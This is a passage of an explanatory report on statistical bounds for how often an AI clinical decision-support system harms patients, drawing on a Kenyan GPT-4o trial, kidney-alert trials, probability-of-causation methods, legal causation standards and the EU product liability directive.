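Running the AI silently could give a lower upper limit on harm at much less cost, because it requires only recommendations, not patient outcomes. Suppose the hospital runs the AI and the protocol on a million old records and finds that they choose differently for 100 patients. Allowing for sampling error, they would differ for at most about 0.012% of similar patients. If the exclusion restriction holds, the AI can't harm anyone else, so it would harm at most about 12,000 people in 100 million decisions. For harms this rare, though, the exclusion restriction has to be almost exactly true. If delays or careless monitoring harmed even 1 patient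 in 5,000, they would harm 20,000 people in 100 million decisions, which is more than the calculated limit.

### Bounds from two published trials

The reports of two large trials of automated decision support contain enough detail to calculate bounds on harm. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kenyan trial that the University of Birmingham called safe. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of pop-up alerts in six American hospitals. The alerts are an older technology, in which a fixed rule flags patients whose blood creatinine has risen sharply, a sign of poor kidney function.

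Neither trial report gives bounds on the harm rate, so the bounds in the table are new calculations from the published counts. The last column allows for sampling error and, in the Kenyan trial, for patients sharing clinicians.

| Trial and bad outcome | With the system | Without it | Limits on H | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.2% to 2.2% | 0 to 2.7% |
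| Kenya, hospitalization or death | 14 of 4,693 (0.3%) | 17 of 4,654 (0.4%) | 0 to 0.3% | 0 to 0.5% |
| Kidney alerts, worsening, dialysis or death | 653 of 3,059 (21.3%) | 622 of 2,971 (20.9%) | 0.4% to 21.3% | 0 to 22.8% |
| Kidney alerts, deaths at two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.5%) | 7.0% to 15.6% | 2.4% to 19.2% |

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The Kenyan trial tested AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it finds a problem. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often see patients without a doctor. They could ignore the advice, so the trial measured the effect of having access to the advice. Treatment failure meant that, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned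 care at a higher level, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

Agweyu and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers rather than individual patients. Patients who see the same officer are all affected by that officer's habits, so the trial's 9,347 patients provide less information than the same number randomized individually. The design effect measures this loss. They planned for a design effect of 1.5, which makes standard errors √1.5, or about 1.22, times as large. Their reported confidence interval is about 1.2 times as wide as it would be for independent patients, so the planning figure seems reasonable. Clustering raises the upper end of the interval for the harm rate only from 2.6% to 2.7%.

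It had a bigger effect on the comparison between the arms. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI arm and 9% in the control arm, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If some clinics see sicker patients, these imbalances could make either arm look worse. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, although the AI arm had more failures in the raw counts. The 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

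News coverage can hide this reversal. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The table's lower limit of 0.2% on the harm rate should not be taken as evidence of harm, because the adjusted results imply a lower limit of zero and the confidence interval starts at zero either way.

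Splitting the results by clinic wouldn't establish whether the AI caused harm. The AI did better in 14 of the 16 clinics, and sampling error alone could explain the other two. With clinics of these sizes, the subgroup formula would give an average lower limit of about 0.5% on the rate of harm even if the AI had no effect anywhere.

Missing outcomes create further uncertainty that a larger trial wouldn't remove. The researchers lost track of 61 patients in the AI arm and 29 in the control arm. In the very unlikely case that all 61 had treatment failures, the upper limit on harm would rise from 2.2% to 3.4%.

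The limits for hospitalization or death are lower because these events were rare. Independent reviewers found no causal link between the tool and any serious adverse event, but they had to judge what would have happened without the AI, and the trial data can't confirm such judgements. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof that the two arms were equally safe, since the trial was too small to detect rare severe events.

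Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to WEMU. A trial of that size could show whether the tool helps on average, but it would barely narrow the bounds on how often the tool causes harm.

The existing data may be more useful for lowering the upper limit. The researchers plan to publish the signals and advice that clinicians saw, together with patients' outcomes. If green signals never affect treatment, a patient whose visit produced only green signals can't have been harmed by the AI system. If half the 102 patients with treatment failures had only green signals, the upper limit would then fall from 2.2% to 1.1%. But a green signal could affect treatment by reassuring a clinician who would otherwise have looked again.

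### Better notes and better health

The clearest benefits of AI Consult were in what clinicians wrote. Family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits in the trial, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the AI. The odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high. These are surrogate outcomes, which researchers measure in place of the health outcomes that patients care about.

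OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), an earlier study of AI Consult, also found an average benefit on surrogates. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. If the two groups of visits were exchangeable, then for every 100 diagnostic errors that clinicians would have made alone, they made 84 with the tool. The tool must have prevented at least 16 of those 100 errors, but it could also have caused up to 84 new ones if it prevented all 100.

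Even if we knew the harm rate for notes, it would not bound the harm rate for patients. A clinician might follow the AI's advice and write an excellent treatment plan, but the patient might react badly to the prescribed drug. A worse note also doesn't always mean a worse outcome, because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician writes. In the trial, clinicians could also copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care did. Agweyu and colleagues found no difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports no significant difference in patient-reported outcomes in the earlier study.

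However, 14 days may be too short to detect some benefits. WEMU describes a four-month-old boy whose clinical officer listened to his heart only because AI Consult prompted her to, and found signs of a heart defect. Without the tool, he might have gone home and still seemed well two weeks later, in which case the trial would have counted him as well either way. The trial would also miss harm that takes more than two weeks to appear, so the upper limit of 2.2% applies only to harm that appears within 14 days.

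### Kidney alerts and deaths at two hospitals

In the American trial, Wilson and colleagues randomized 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. For patients in one arm, the software showed staff an alert when they opened the patient's record, while for the rest it logged the alert without showing it. Across all six hospitals, showing the alerts made almost no difference to the main outcome. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients whose alerts were shown died within 14 days, compared with 8.5% of those whose alerts were hidden.

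Taken at face value, the results imply that the alerts caused the deaths of at least 7.0% of patients at those two hospitals. Allowing for sampling error lowers this minimum to 2.4%. The excess deaths would amount to 0.9% of all patients in the trial, so they would also prove some harm in the trial as a whole.

Wilson and colleagues had planned to look for differences between hospitals, but they chose to compare teaching with non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results. The 2.4% figure isn't adjusted for that choice. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and some of those divisions are likely to show a large difference by chance. Wilson and colleagues also tested for differences in the death rate across all six hospitals, which doesn't depend on how the hospitals are grouped. That test gave a P value of 0.05, which is weak evidence of a real difference, because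 chance alone would produce differences at least that large about 1 time in 20.

The main outcome gives even less support. At the non-teaching hospitals, it occurred in 24.3% of patients with alerts and 16.3% of patients without them. Averaged over the whole trial, this difference gives a lower limit of about 1.0% on how often the alerts caused harm. But if the alerts had no effect, splitting the trial into its six hospitals would still give an average lower limit of about 1.0% because of sampling error.

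It is also unclear how the alerts could have caused so many deaths. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a meta-analysis, reports that Wilson and colleagues believed the harm was real and suggested unnecessary intravenous fluids as one possible cause. Across the trial, alerts raised the share of patients with an order for intravenous fluids within a day by only 3.8 percentage points. If the alerts only ever added orders, and did so equally at every hospital, the extra fluids can't account for a 7-point rise in deaths. Staff at the two hospitals may have responded more strongly than staff elsewhere, but the changes in care that Wilson and colleagues measured did not appear to explain the deaths.

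Other trials have not settled the question. The meta-analysis found that most studies showed no effect of kidney alerts on deaths, but it linked the alerts to more dialysis. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a later trial, notes that a 2015 trial found more dialysis among surgical-ward patients who had alerts. The two trials found harm in different subgroups and for different outcomes. Chance would tend to produce this pattern, but alerts could also cause different harms in different places.

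The data from the six hospitals are public under the title *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020). Researchers could apply Kallus's estimator to them, using hospital type as one of many characteristics. If the lower end of the confidence interval stayed above zero, the case for real harm would be stronger. A new trial at non-teaching hospitals would be a better test, because it would look for harm in different patients from those whose results suggested looking there.

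## When one person has been harmed, how probable is it that the AI was the cause?

A trial can put limits on the probability that an AI system caused one person's bad outcome, if that person is similar enough to the trial's patients. The limits often run from 0 to 100%, but one extra fact about the patient can narrow them greatly.

As Ann's headache showed, predicting what a treatment will do is a different task from explaining what it did. For high-risk pneumonia patients, the risk is 11% with the AI and 18% under the protocol. A doctor can choose the AI based on these figures, but can't tell from them whether a patient who then ends up in intensive care would have avoided it under the protocol. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2016) traces this distinction to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1843 that the effects of causes are far easier to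 study than the causes of effects.

### From the harm rate to the probability of causation

The probability of causation is H divided by p1. The trial gives us p1, so we can divide both limits on H by it:

max(0, 1 − p0/p1) ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1).

With the AI, 250 of the 5,000 low-risk patients need intensive care, compared with 100 under the protocol. At most 100 of the 250 would have been admitted anyway, so the AI caused at least 150 of the admissions. If all we know about a patient is that he is one of the 250, the probability that the AI caused his admission is at least 150/250, or 60%. The formula gives the same answer, since 1 − 2%/5% = 60%. The upper limit is 100%, because the AI could have caused all 250 admissions if it also prevented the 100 that would have occurred under the protocol.

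Across all patients, the AI lowers the risk from 10% to 8%. From these totals alone, the family can't narrow down the probability that the AI caused the harm, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

If a study measures the outcome on a scale, we have to specify how bad the actual outcome was and how much better the alternative would have been. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) gives sharp limits of the same form for any two cut-offs, but describes them as often wide in practice. In the earlier length-of-stay example, of every 10,000 patients, 200 had a long stay in intensive care with the AI and 100 did under the protocol. For a patient who had a long stay with the AI, the probability that he would have avoided a long stay under the protocol is at least 50%. But the lower limit on the probability that he would have avoided intensive care altogether is zero, because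 1,000 patients were admitted under the protocol.

### The doubling-of-risk rule

If the AI at least doubles the risk of a bad outcome, p0/p1 is at most one-half, so the probability of causation is at least one-half. Experts in court often use this test to conclude that an exposure more likely than not caused the injury if the risk ratio, p1/p0, is above 2.

Dawid and his co-authors discuss benfluorex, a French diabetes drug that many people also took to suppress their appetite. A study of more than a million diabetic patients found that those who took it were 3.1 times as likely to be hospitalized for heart valve disease as those who didn't (95% interval 2.4 to 4.0). If that were the true causal risk ratio for a woman who took the drug and developed the disease, the probability that the drug caused it would be at least 68%, or 58% at the lower end of the interval. But the study wasn't randomized,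 and its adjustments for other differences between the groups were fairly crude. A smaller study compared 27 people who had the disease with 54 who didn't. Such studies yield an odds ratio, which is close to the risk ratio only when the disease is rare. Dawid and his co-authors therefore advise a judge to be doubly wary of this kind of evidence.

The doubling rule doesn't work in reverse, because a risk ratio below 2 doesn't settle whether the AI was probably the cause. At the two non-teaching hospitals in the American trial of kidney alerts, 59 of the 379 patients with alerts died, compared with 33 of the 386 without. If that difference is real, the risk ratio is still only about 1.8, and the probability that the alerts caused a given death among patients with alerts is between 45% and 100%. It is 45% if the alerts never saved anybody. If they did save some patients, they must have caused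 more deaths than the difference between the groups, so the probability is higher.

If the AI never helps anyone, an assumption called monotonicity, the probability of causation is exactly 1 − p0/p1, which is below one-half when the risk ratio is below 2. But the pneumonia trial contradicts monotonicity, as we saw earlier.

To show from the arm risks alone that the AI was probably not the cause, we need an upper limit below one-half. This is possible only if more than half of people do badly under the comparator. For example, if 90% do badly under the comparator and 80% with the AI, the upper limit is 10/80, or 12.5%.

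### What must be true of the patient

The 60% figure applies to a patient picked at random from the low-risk patients in the AI arm who needed intensive care. Suppose we want to apply it to the man with pneumonia, who was not in the trial but whose severity score would have put him in the low-risk half. Dawid and colleagues set out what we would have to accept:

1. He is exchangeable with the low-risk patients in the AI arm. His risk with the AI was then 5%, like theirs.
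2. He is exchangeable with the low-risk patients in the protocol arm. Before anyone chose his treatment, his risk under the protocol was then 2%.
3. Once we know that he was low-risk, the fact that he had the AI gives us no further information about his potential outcomes. His risk under the protocol is then still 2% after we learn that he had the AI.

If the harmed person is exchangeable with both trial groups, the groups must be exchangeable with each other. Randomization makes the groups exchangeable, apart from chance differences, but it does not ensure that he resembles either one. He might not if the hospital now treats different patients or uses a newer model than it did during the trial.

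The third premise is easy to overlook. We need the risk that a patient who had the AI would have faced under the protocol, which nobody can observe. We can substitute the risk in the protocol arm only if the decision to use the AI was uninformative about that risk. This condition holds for anyone in the trial, because their treatment was assigned at random, and for patients at a hospital that uses the AI for everyone.

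Whether it holds can also depend on who is judging. In the aspirin example, 30% of people recovered with aspirin and 12% without it, so the probability that the aspirin cured Ann is at least 60%. Ann already knew how bad her headache was, so she learns nothing new from her decision to take aspirin. But as Dawid and colleagues point out, an onlooker might reasonably infer from that decision that the headache was bad, and so expect a poorer recovery with or without aspirin. The man's doctor and a court could differ in the same way.

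### When the doctor turned to the AI because the case looked bad

Suppose that, after the trial, doctors at the hospital can choose when to use the AI. Out of every 5,000 patients with low severity scores, they use it for 500 who look worse than their scores suggest. The man was one of those 500.

| Patients with low severity scores | Number | Intensive care in practice | Intensive care if all had the protocol |
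|---|---|---|---|
| Looked ill, had the AI | 500 | 80 | 80 |
| Looked well, had the protocol | 4,500 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 5,000 | 100 | 100 |

The third column comes from the records, and the total of 100 in the last column comes from the trial's protocol arm. Of these 100, 20 are among the patients who looked well, because those patients had the protocol and 20 of them were admitted. The other 80 must be among the 500 who looked ill. With the AI, 80 of those 500 were also admitted, so on average the AI made no difference to how often patients like the man were admitted. The probability that it caused his admission is between 0 and 100%, and the 60% figure was wrong for him.

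This calculation is a case of the bounds that Tian and Pearl derived for a trial combined with records. Let p be the frequency of the bad outcome in the records, and q the share of people in the records who had the AI and the bad outcome. The lower limit is

(p − p0) / q,

or zero if that is larger. The upper limit is (1 − p0 − the share who had the comparator and did well) / q, or 100% if that is smaller. The trial's AI arm isn't needed, because the records already show how people who chose the AI fared with it. Xie and Li note that these limits are tight and need no assumption about the causal structure. The trial and the records do have to describe the same kind of people, though. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove that limits of this type are also sharp for more than two treatments or outcome levels, which would cover an AI that chooses among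 several antibiotics.

Records can also strengthen the case for causation. Dawid and colleagues add records to the aspirin example in which 12% of all people took no aspirin and recovered. According to the trial, only 12% of people would recover without aspirin, so this group includes all of them. Therefore nobody who took aspirin would have recovered without it, and the probability that it cured Ann rises from at least 60% to 100%.

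### How the answer depends on what we know

When all three premises hold for the patients, we can combine the trial's severity scores with its log of changed cases. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Per 10,000 patients | Number | Intensive care with the AI | Intensive care under the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, changed | 1,000 | 170 | 20 |
| Low-risk, unchanged | 4,000 | 80 | 80 |
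| High-risk, changed | 1,000 | 70 | 420 |
| High-risk, unchanged | 4,000 | 480 | 480 |

The next table gives the probability that the AI caused a patient's admission, given that the patient had the AI and went to intensive care. The middle column uses only the two risks in the patient's own group, plus the exclusion restriction for unchanged cases. The last column uses all the trial's results, even if we don't know which row of the table above the patient belongs to.

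| What we know about the patient | From the risks in his group | From all the results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0 to 100% | 19% to 30% |
| Low-risk | 60% to 100% | 60% to 68% |
| High-risk | 0 to 100% | 0 to 13% |
| Low-risk and changed | 88% to 100% | 88% to 100% |
| High-risk and changed | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 |

If we know nothing more about the patient, we can only treat him as one of the 800 admitted with the AI. The low-risk changed cases show that the AI caused at least 150 of these admissions, and the exclusion restriction means it caused at most 240. Dividing by 800 puts the probability that the AI caused his admission between 19% and 30%. A characteristic can therefore narrow the limits even when we can't observe it in the patient, as long as the trial recorded it. Dawid and colleagues prove that using a characteristic this way never widens the limits.

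Learning more about the patient can widen the bounds, however. For a high-risk patient who was admitted, the probability that the AI was the cause is at most 70/550, or 13%, because the AI did not change the treatment in 480 of the 550 admissions. If we then learn that the AI did change his treatment, the range becomes 0 to 100%. On average, the AI greatly helped the high-risk patients whose treatment it changed, but it could still have harmed all 70 of them who were admitted.

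These answers are consistent because they apply to patients about whom we know different things, just as the chance of rain changes when we look out of the window.

### Which facts belong in the reference group

The reference group is the set of trial patients whose results we apply to the person. In principle, it should match the person on every known fact that helps predict how patients fare with the AI or the comparator. If we leave out a relevant fact, such as the man's low severity score, our answer describes an average over patients who differ from him in ways we know about.

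As before, we can only match on facts that the treatment can't affect. The AI's recommendation qualifies, even though the AI produced it, because the hospital can log the recommendation for patients in both arms. The man's condition on the third day doesn't qualify, because the treatment can affect it, so we need the methods for intermediate outcomes described earlier. We also can't match on a fact that the trial didn't record. If the doctor testifies that the man looked grey and confused, but the trial contains no such descriptions, we have no group to compare him with.

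Closer matching also leaves fewer patients. With 2,000 patients in each arm, 50 low-risk patients were admitted with the AI and 20 under the protocol. The estimated lower limit for a low-risk patient is still 60%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 76%. For a low-risk changed case, the numbers are only 34 and 4, but the difference between the arms is so large that the interval still runs from about 67% to 96%. A smaller group isn't always less conclusive, but the parties to a dispute have a motive to pick whichever group suits them. It would be safer to agree on which facts are relevant before looking at the results.

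A harm can have more than one cause, so the probability that the AI caused it shouldn't be reduced just because there are other possible causes. Dawid and colleagues give the example of Ted, who smoked for 20 years, lived beside a polluted road and developed lung cancer. The smoking and the pollution may both have caused his cancer, meaning that he would not have developed it if either had been absent. The two probabilities can therefore add up to more than 100%. If a late diagnosis was 70% likely to have caused the man's admission, the AI could still be 88% likely to have caused it.

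### When nobody knows whether the exposure happened

Sometimes it isn't certain that the person was exposed. For instance, a hospital may not know whether a doctor read the AI's advice. We then have to multiply the probability of causation by the probability that the person was exposed, given the bad outcome.

Dawid and colleagues apply this to a child-protection case in which an infant had an acute life-threatening event and doctors suspected abuse. They distinguish three questions: how likely an abused child is to have such an event, how likely it is that a child who had one was abused, and how likely it is that abuse caused the event. Other statisticians had analysed the second question, and Dawid and colleagues take up the third.

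The upper limit is the probability that the child was abused, given the event, because abuse that didn't happen can't have caused anything. Their estimate is 4.3%. The lower limit is

1 − (probability of no abuse, given the event) / (probability of no abuse before the event),

or zero if that is larger. They had no data on how likely abuse was before the event, so they tried average values of 50% and 10%. Both are higher than 4.3%, so the lower limit is zero and the final range is 0 to 4.3%. A starting value of 1% would have raised the lower limit to about 3%.

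They warn against drawing any conclusion about the actual case. Their data came from published studies of varying quality that could not support causal claims, and they ignored everything that might distinguish this infant from others. But the example shows that doubt about the exposure can bring the upper limit far below 100%.

The same multiplication gives the range for a low-risk pneumonia patient when the log is missing. Of the 250 low-risk patients admitted with the AI, 170 were changed cases, so there is a 68% chance that the AI changed his treatment. If it did, the probability that it caused his admission is between 88% and 100%. The overall probability that the AI caused his admission is therefore between 60% and 68%.

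### More likely than not

In many civil cases, a claimant has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. Dawid and colleagues propose that a court relying only on statistics should find causation if the lower limit on the probability of causation is above 50% with high probability, and rule it out only if the upper limit is below 50%. If the range includes 50%, the statistics are inconclusive and the court may need other evidence.

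By this rule, a trial with 2,000 patients in each arm is enough for a low-risk changed case, because the lower end of the confidence interval is above 50%. It isn't enough for a low-risk patient whose log is missing, because the lower end is then 33%.

A court might prefer a single number to a range. It could get one by starting with a prior belief about how common each of the four types of person is and updating that belief with the trial data. A referee argued that Dawid and his colleagues should do this, because someone whose beliefs don't amount to precise probabilities can be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose money. They reply that this argument only covers bets that can be settled, and nobody can settle a bet on what would have happened to Ann without the aspirin. The single number would also always depend on the prior belief, however large the trial. They may be right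 that there is no exact value to find, but a judge still has to decide, and they express sympathy for one whose best evidence puts the probability between 40% and 80%.

The legal scholar Elissa Gentry objects to using any fixed probability to keep a case from a jury. Her paper *Damned Causation* describes an Ohio case about a boy who died of a head injury after a hospital sent him home. An expert put his chance of survival with surgery at around 50%, and the trial court decided that this was too weak for a jury to consider causation. Some courts have required that the patient had a chance of survival above 50% before the doctor's mistake. Gentry thinks the doubling rule is the most reasonable explanation for this requirement, because a mistake can't double a risk of death that is already above 50%.

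She shows how strict the doubling rule would be for speeding. According to one review, each 1% increase in speed raises the risk of a crash by about 2%. A driver in a 70 mph zone would then have to go 105 mph to double the risk, so under the rule no jury could find that driving at 90 mph had caused a crash. Driving at 90 mph raises the risk by about 57%. If speeding never prevents a crash, the probability that it caused a given crash at that speed is about 36%. The statistics alone would not prove the claim, but skid marks or a witness might, and a fixed threshold would stop the jury from considering that evidence.

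Gentry divides injured people into those whose injuries were avoidable and those whose injuries were inevitable. She wants courts to estimate the avoidable share among people like the claimant, and then look for evidence about which group the claimant belongs to. The avoidable share is the same as the probability of causation. We can calculate it from the difference in risk only if the defendant's conduct never protected anyone. This is plausible for a missed diagnosis, but for an AI that changes treatments, the difference gives only a lower limit.

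Fixed thresholds can also deny compensation to a whole class of people, which Gentry fears would weaken the incentive to be careful. In the pneumonia trial, a court that ignored severity and the log would put the probability that the AI caused the harm at 19% to 30% for every patient. None of the 800 patients would be compensated, although the AI harmed at least 150 of them. A court that considered severity would compensate all 250 low-risk patients, including at least 80 whom the AI did not harm. It would compensate none of the 550 high-risk patients, although the AI may have harmed up to 70 of them. Some courts have responded to these all-or-nothing results by treating a lost chance of survival as an injury in itself. Gentry considers this a symptom of courts' difficulty with statistics.

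### What the EU directive presumes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the rules on liability for defective products and counts software as a product. Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. But a court must presume the causal link in either of these situations:

- The claimant has established that the product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
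- The claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the link, even after the defendant has disclosed evidence, and shows that the link is likely. Technical or scientific complexity is the main example of such a difficulty.

In the second situation, the court may also have to presume the defect if the claimant shows that one is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. None of them applies merely because somebody used an AI system and a bad outcome followed.

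The directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, leave the ordinary standard of proof to national law. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, that standard often requires a high degree of probability, but a claimant who faces excessive difficulty in proving the case only has to show that the defect is a likely cause. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology and add that claimants need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that they face such difficulty. A lower limit of 60% might well be enough for a court, but it is hard to predict how a court would treat 19% to 30%.

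Even if the trial gives a high probability that the AI caused the harm, the AI's defect might not have caused it. The trial compares the AI with a fixed protocol, but the directive concerns damage caused by the defect, so the natural comparator is the same AI without the defect. Suppose the AI misreads allergy records. It might have harmed a patient with no allergies by choosing a worse antibiotic than the protocol would have, but the misreading would not have caused that harm.

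Courts have also chosen comparators on policy grounds. When governments sued tobacco companies over health costs, the companies could argue that smokers save governments money by dying early. According to Dawid and colleagues, courts usually rejected this defence and compared the actual costs with those in an imagined world where people live just as long but smoke less and are healthier.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left products from 9 December under neither the new directive nor the old one, so a correction circulated by the Council of the European Union (2026) changed the date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, but a product counts as new under the recitals if a software update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies it. Member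 states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive, and Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June.

The directive's rules on evidence could matter as much as its presumptions about causation. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant does not, the court must presume that the product was defective. The recitals extend this presumption to products that lack logging functions required by law. For a low-risk pneumonia patient, the court could use the log to check whether the AI changed his treatment. If it did, the probability that the AI caused his admission would rise from between 60% and 68% to at least 88%; if it did not, the probability would fall to zero, provided the exclusion restriction holds.

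## Do the bounds still hold after deployment?

A trial's bounds on harm hold after deployment if similar patients face the same risks as in the trial, both with the AI and under the comparator. If only the mix of patients changes, the hospital can recalculate the bounds for the new mix. Changes in the AI, its users or the comparator are harder to allow for, and once the hospital uses the AI for every patient, it can no longer observe how patients do without it.

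### What has to stay the same

Carrying a result from a trial to other patients or conditions goes by the name of transport. The bounds that Kallus derived use only the two risks within each group of similar patients, p1(X) and p0(X), and the size of each group. The hospital can count how many patients of each kind it now treats, so it needs the trial only for the risks. These have to be the same in deployment as they were in the trial, which is unlikely unless four other things also stay the same:

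- the AI system,
- the comparator,
- how users respond to the AI,
- the absence of interference between patients.

*A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) adds a condition called overlap, meaning every kind of patient in the new population had some chance of being in the trial. *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (2019) also requires that taking part in the trial affects outcomes only through the assigned treatment. If nurses were more careful because researchers were watching, both risks would be lower in the trial than in ordinary use.

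Transporting a single value of H requires more than transporting bounds, because Y(1) and Y(0) must also pair up in the same way in both settings. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 5% of low-risk patients need intensive care with the AI and 2% under the protocol. At the first, the AI harms 3% of them and helps nobody. At the second, it harms 5% and helps the 2% who would have needed intensive care under the protocol. Applying the first hospital's H of 3% to the second would be wrong even though both risks match, but the bounds of 3% to 5% are correct at both.

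### A different mix of patients

Half the patients in the pneumonia trial were low-risk. Suppose the hospital now uses the AI in a clinic where 80% are low-risk, and the risks within each group haven't changed. The overall figures are then averages of the group figures, with the low-risk group weighted 80% instead of 50%.

| | Intensive care under the protocol | Intensive care with the AI | Limits on H from the risks | Limits on H with changed cases known |
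|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 2% | 5% | 3% to 5% | 3% to 3.4% |
| High-risk | 18% | 11% | 0 to 11% | 0 to 1.4% |
| Trial (50% low-risk) | 10% | 8% | 1.5% to 8% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Clinic (80% low-risk) | 5.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% to 6.2% | 2.4% to 3.0% |

The AI reduced admissions in the trial, but in the clinic it raises them from 5.2% to 6.2%. It does net harm wherever more than 70% of patients are low-risk, because the 3-point rise in admissions among low-risk patients then outweighs the 7-point drop among high-risk ones. A hospital that still quoted the trial's range of 1.5% to 2.4% for the harm rate would understate the harm, since the lowest possible rate in the clinic is 2.4%.

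Reweighting also changes the sampling error. With 2,000 patients in each arm of the trial, the 95% interval for the excess risk among low-risk patients was 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error therefore reduces the lower limit in the clinic from 2.4% to 1.1%.

The narrower range in the last column relies on the two risks and on two assumptions: the AI departs from the protocol as often as it did in the trial, and patients whose treatment it changes have the same outcomes as they did there. The hospital can check the first assumption by running the protocol on the clinic's patients. Suppose the AI changes the treatment of 30% of low-risk patients in the clinic, compared with 20% in the trial. If each kind of patient still has the same outcomes, the AI harms between 3.6% and 4.4% of patients, so the earlier upper limit of 3.0% was too low.

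The severity score also has to capture the differences between trial and clinic patients that affect their outcomes. For example, low-risk patients in the clinic might be older than those in the trial and do worse on any antibiotic. If the clinic kept records while it still used the protocol, the hospital can check whether 2% of low-risk patients and 18% of high-risk patients needed intensive care.

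### Groups that were not in the trial

Trials often exclude people the deployed system will treat. *Identification strategies for combining an experimental study with external data* (2024) gives strict eligibility criteria as a common reason. In an example from *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024), the trial's criteria excluded 2% of the target population, including pregnant people and those under 18. Another 8% resembled very few trial participants, who would have had extreme weights in the calculation. The paper proposes separating out such groups and using sensitivity analysis to test how much they could change the result.

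Trial data alone can't show whether a trend among the patients in a trial continues among those it excluded. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) considers HIV trials that admitted only people whose count of CD4 immune cells was below a set level. Even if we knew exactly how the treatment's effect varied with the count below that level, we would need a further assumption to know anything about its effect above it.

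Bounds can make this ignorance explicit. Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients are children, whom the trial excluded, and the other 90% have the mix of low-risk and high-risk patients described above. The trial has no data on children, so the AI could harm none of them or all of them. Across all the clinic's patients, H is therefore at least 90% of 2.4%, or about 2.2%, and at most 10% plus 90% of 3.0%, or 12.7%.

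The hospital can lower the upper limit without another trial. If it runs the AI silently and finds that it would change the treatment of 15% of children, the AI can harm at most those 15%, and the overall limit falls to 4.2%. If the hospital then uses the AI for children and 4% of them need intensive care, the limit falls to 3.1%. But neither step can show that the AI harmed any child.

### When baseline risk is different

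Suppose another hospital's records show that 10% of its low-risk patients needed intensive care under the protocol, compared with 2% in the trial. Reweighting by severity won't work there, because p0(X) is different.

Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, describe an alternative that holds fixed the share of people killed by the treatment among those who would otherwise have survived. Their example is an invented trial of Russian roulette in Los Angeles. During the trial, 1% of people who don't play die, compared with 17.5% of those who do. In New York, 5% die without playing. A revolver with six chambers kills one in six of those who would otherwise have survived, wherever they live. If everyone in New York had to play, 5% plus one-sixth of the other 95%, or 20.8%, would die. Neither the death rate among players nor the ratio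 of the two rates should carry over from Los Angeles to New York.

For an AI system, the corresponding quantity is the chance that it harms a person who would have done well under the comparator:

chance of harm = H / (1 − p0).

Among low-risk patients in the trial, H is between 3% and 5%, and 98% would do well under the protocol. The chance of harm among those who would do well is therefore between 3.1% and 5.1%. At the other hospital, 90% of low-risk patients would do well under the protocol. If the chance of harm among them is the same as in the trial, H for low-risk patients there is between 2.8% and 4.6%.

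This still gives little information about the AI's average effect. To predict that, Cinelli and Pearl also assume that the chance of the treatment saving a person who would otherwise have done badly stays the same. Then between 4.6% and 12.8% of low-risk patients at the other hospital would need intensive care with the AI, compared with 10% without it, so the AI could lower the rate or raise it. The trial is consistent with an AI that harms 3% of low-risk patients and helps none, or one that harms 5% and helps everyone who would otherwise have done badly, so the lowest harm rate goes with the worst average result.

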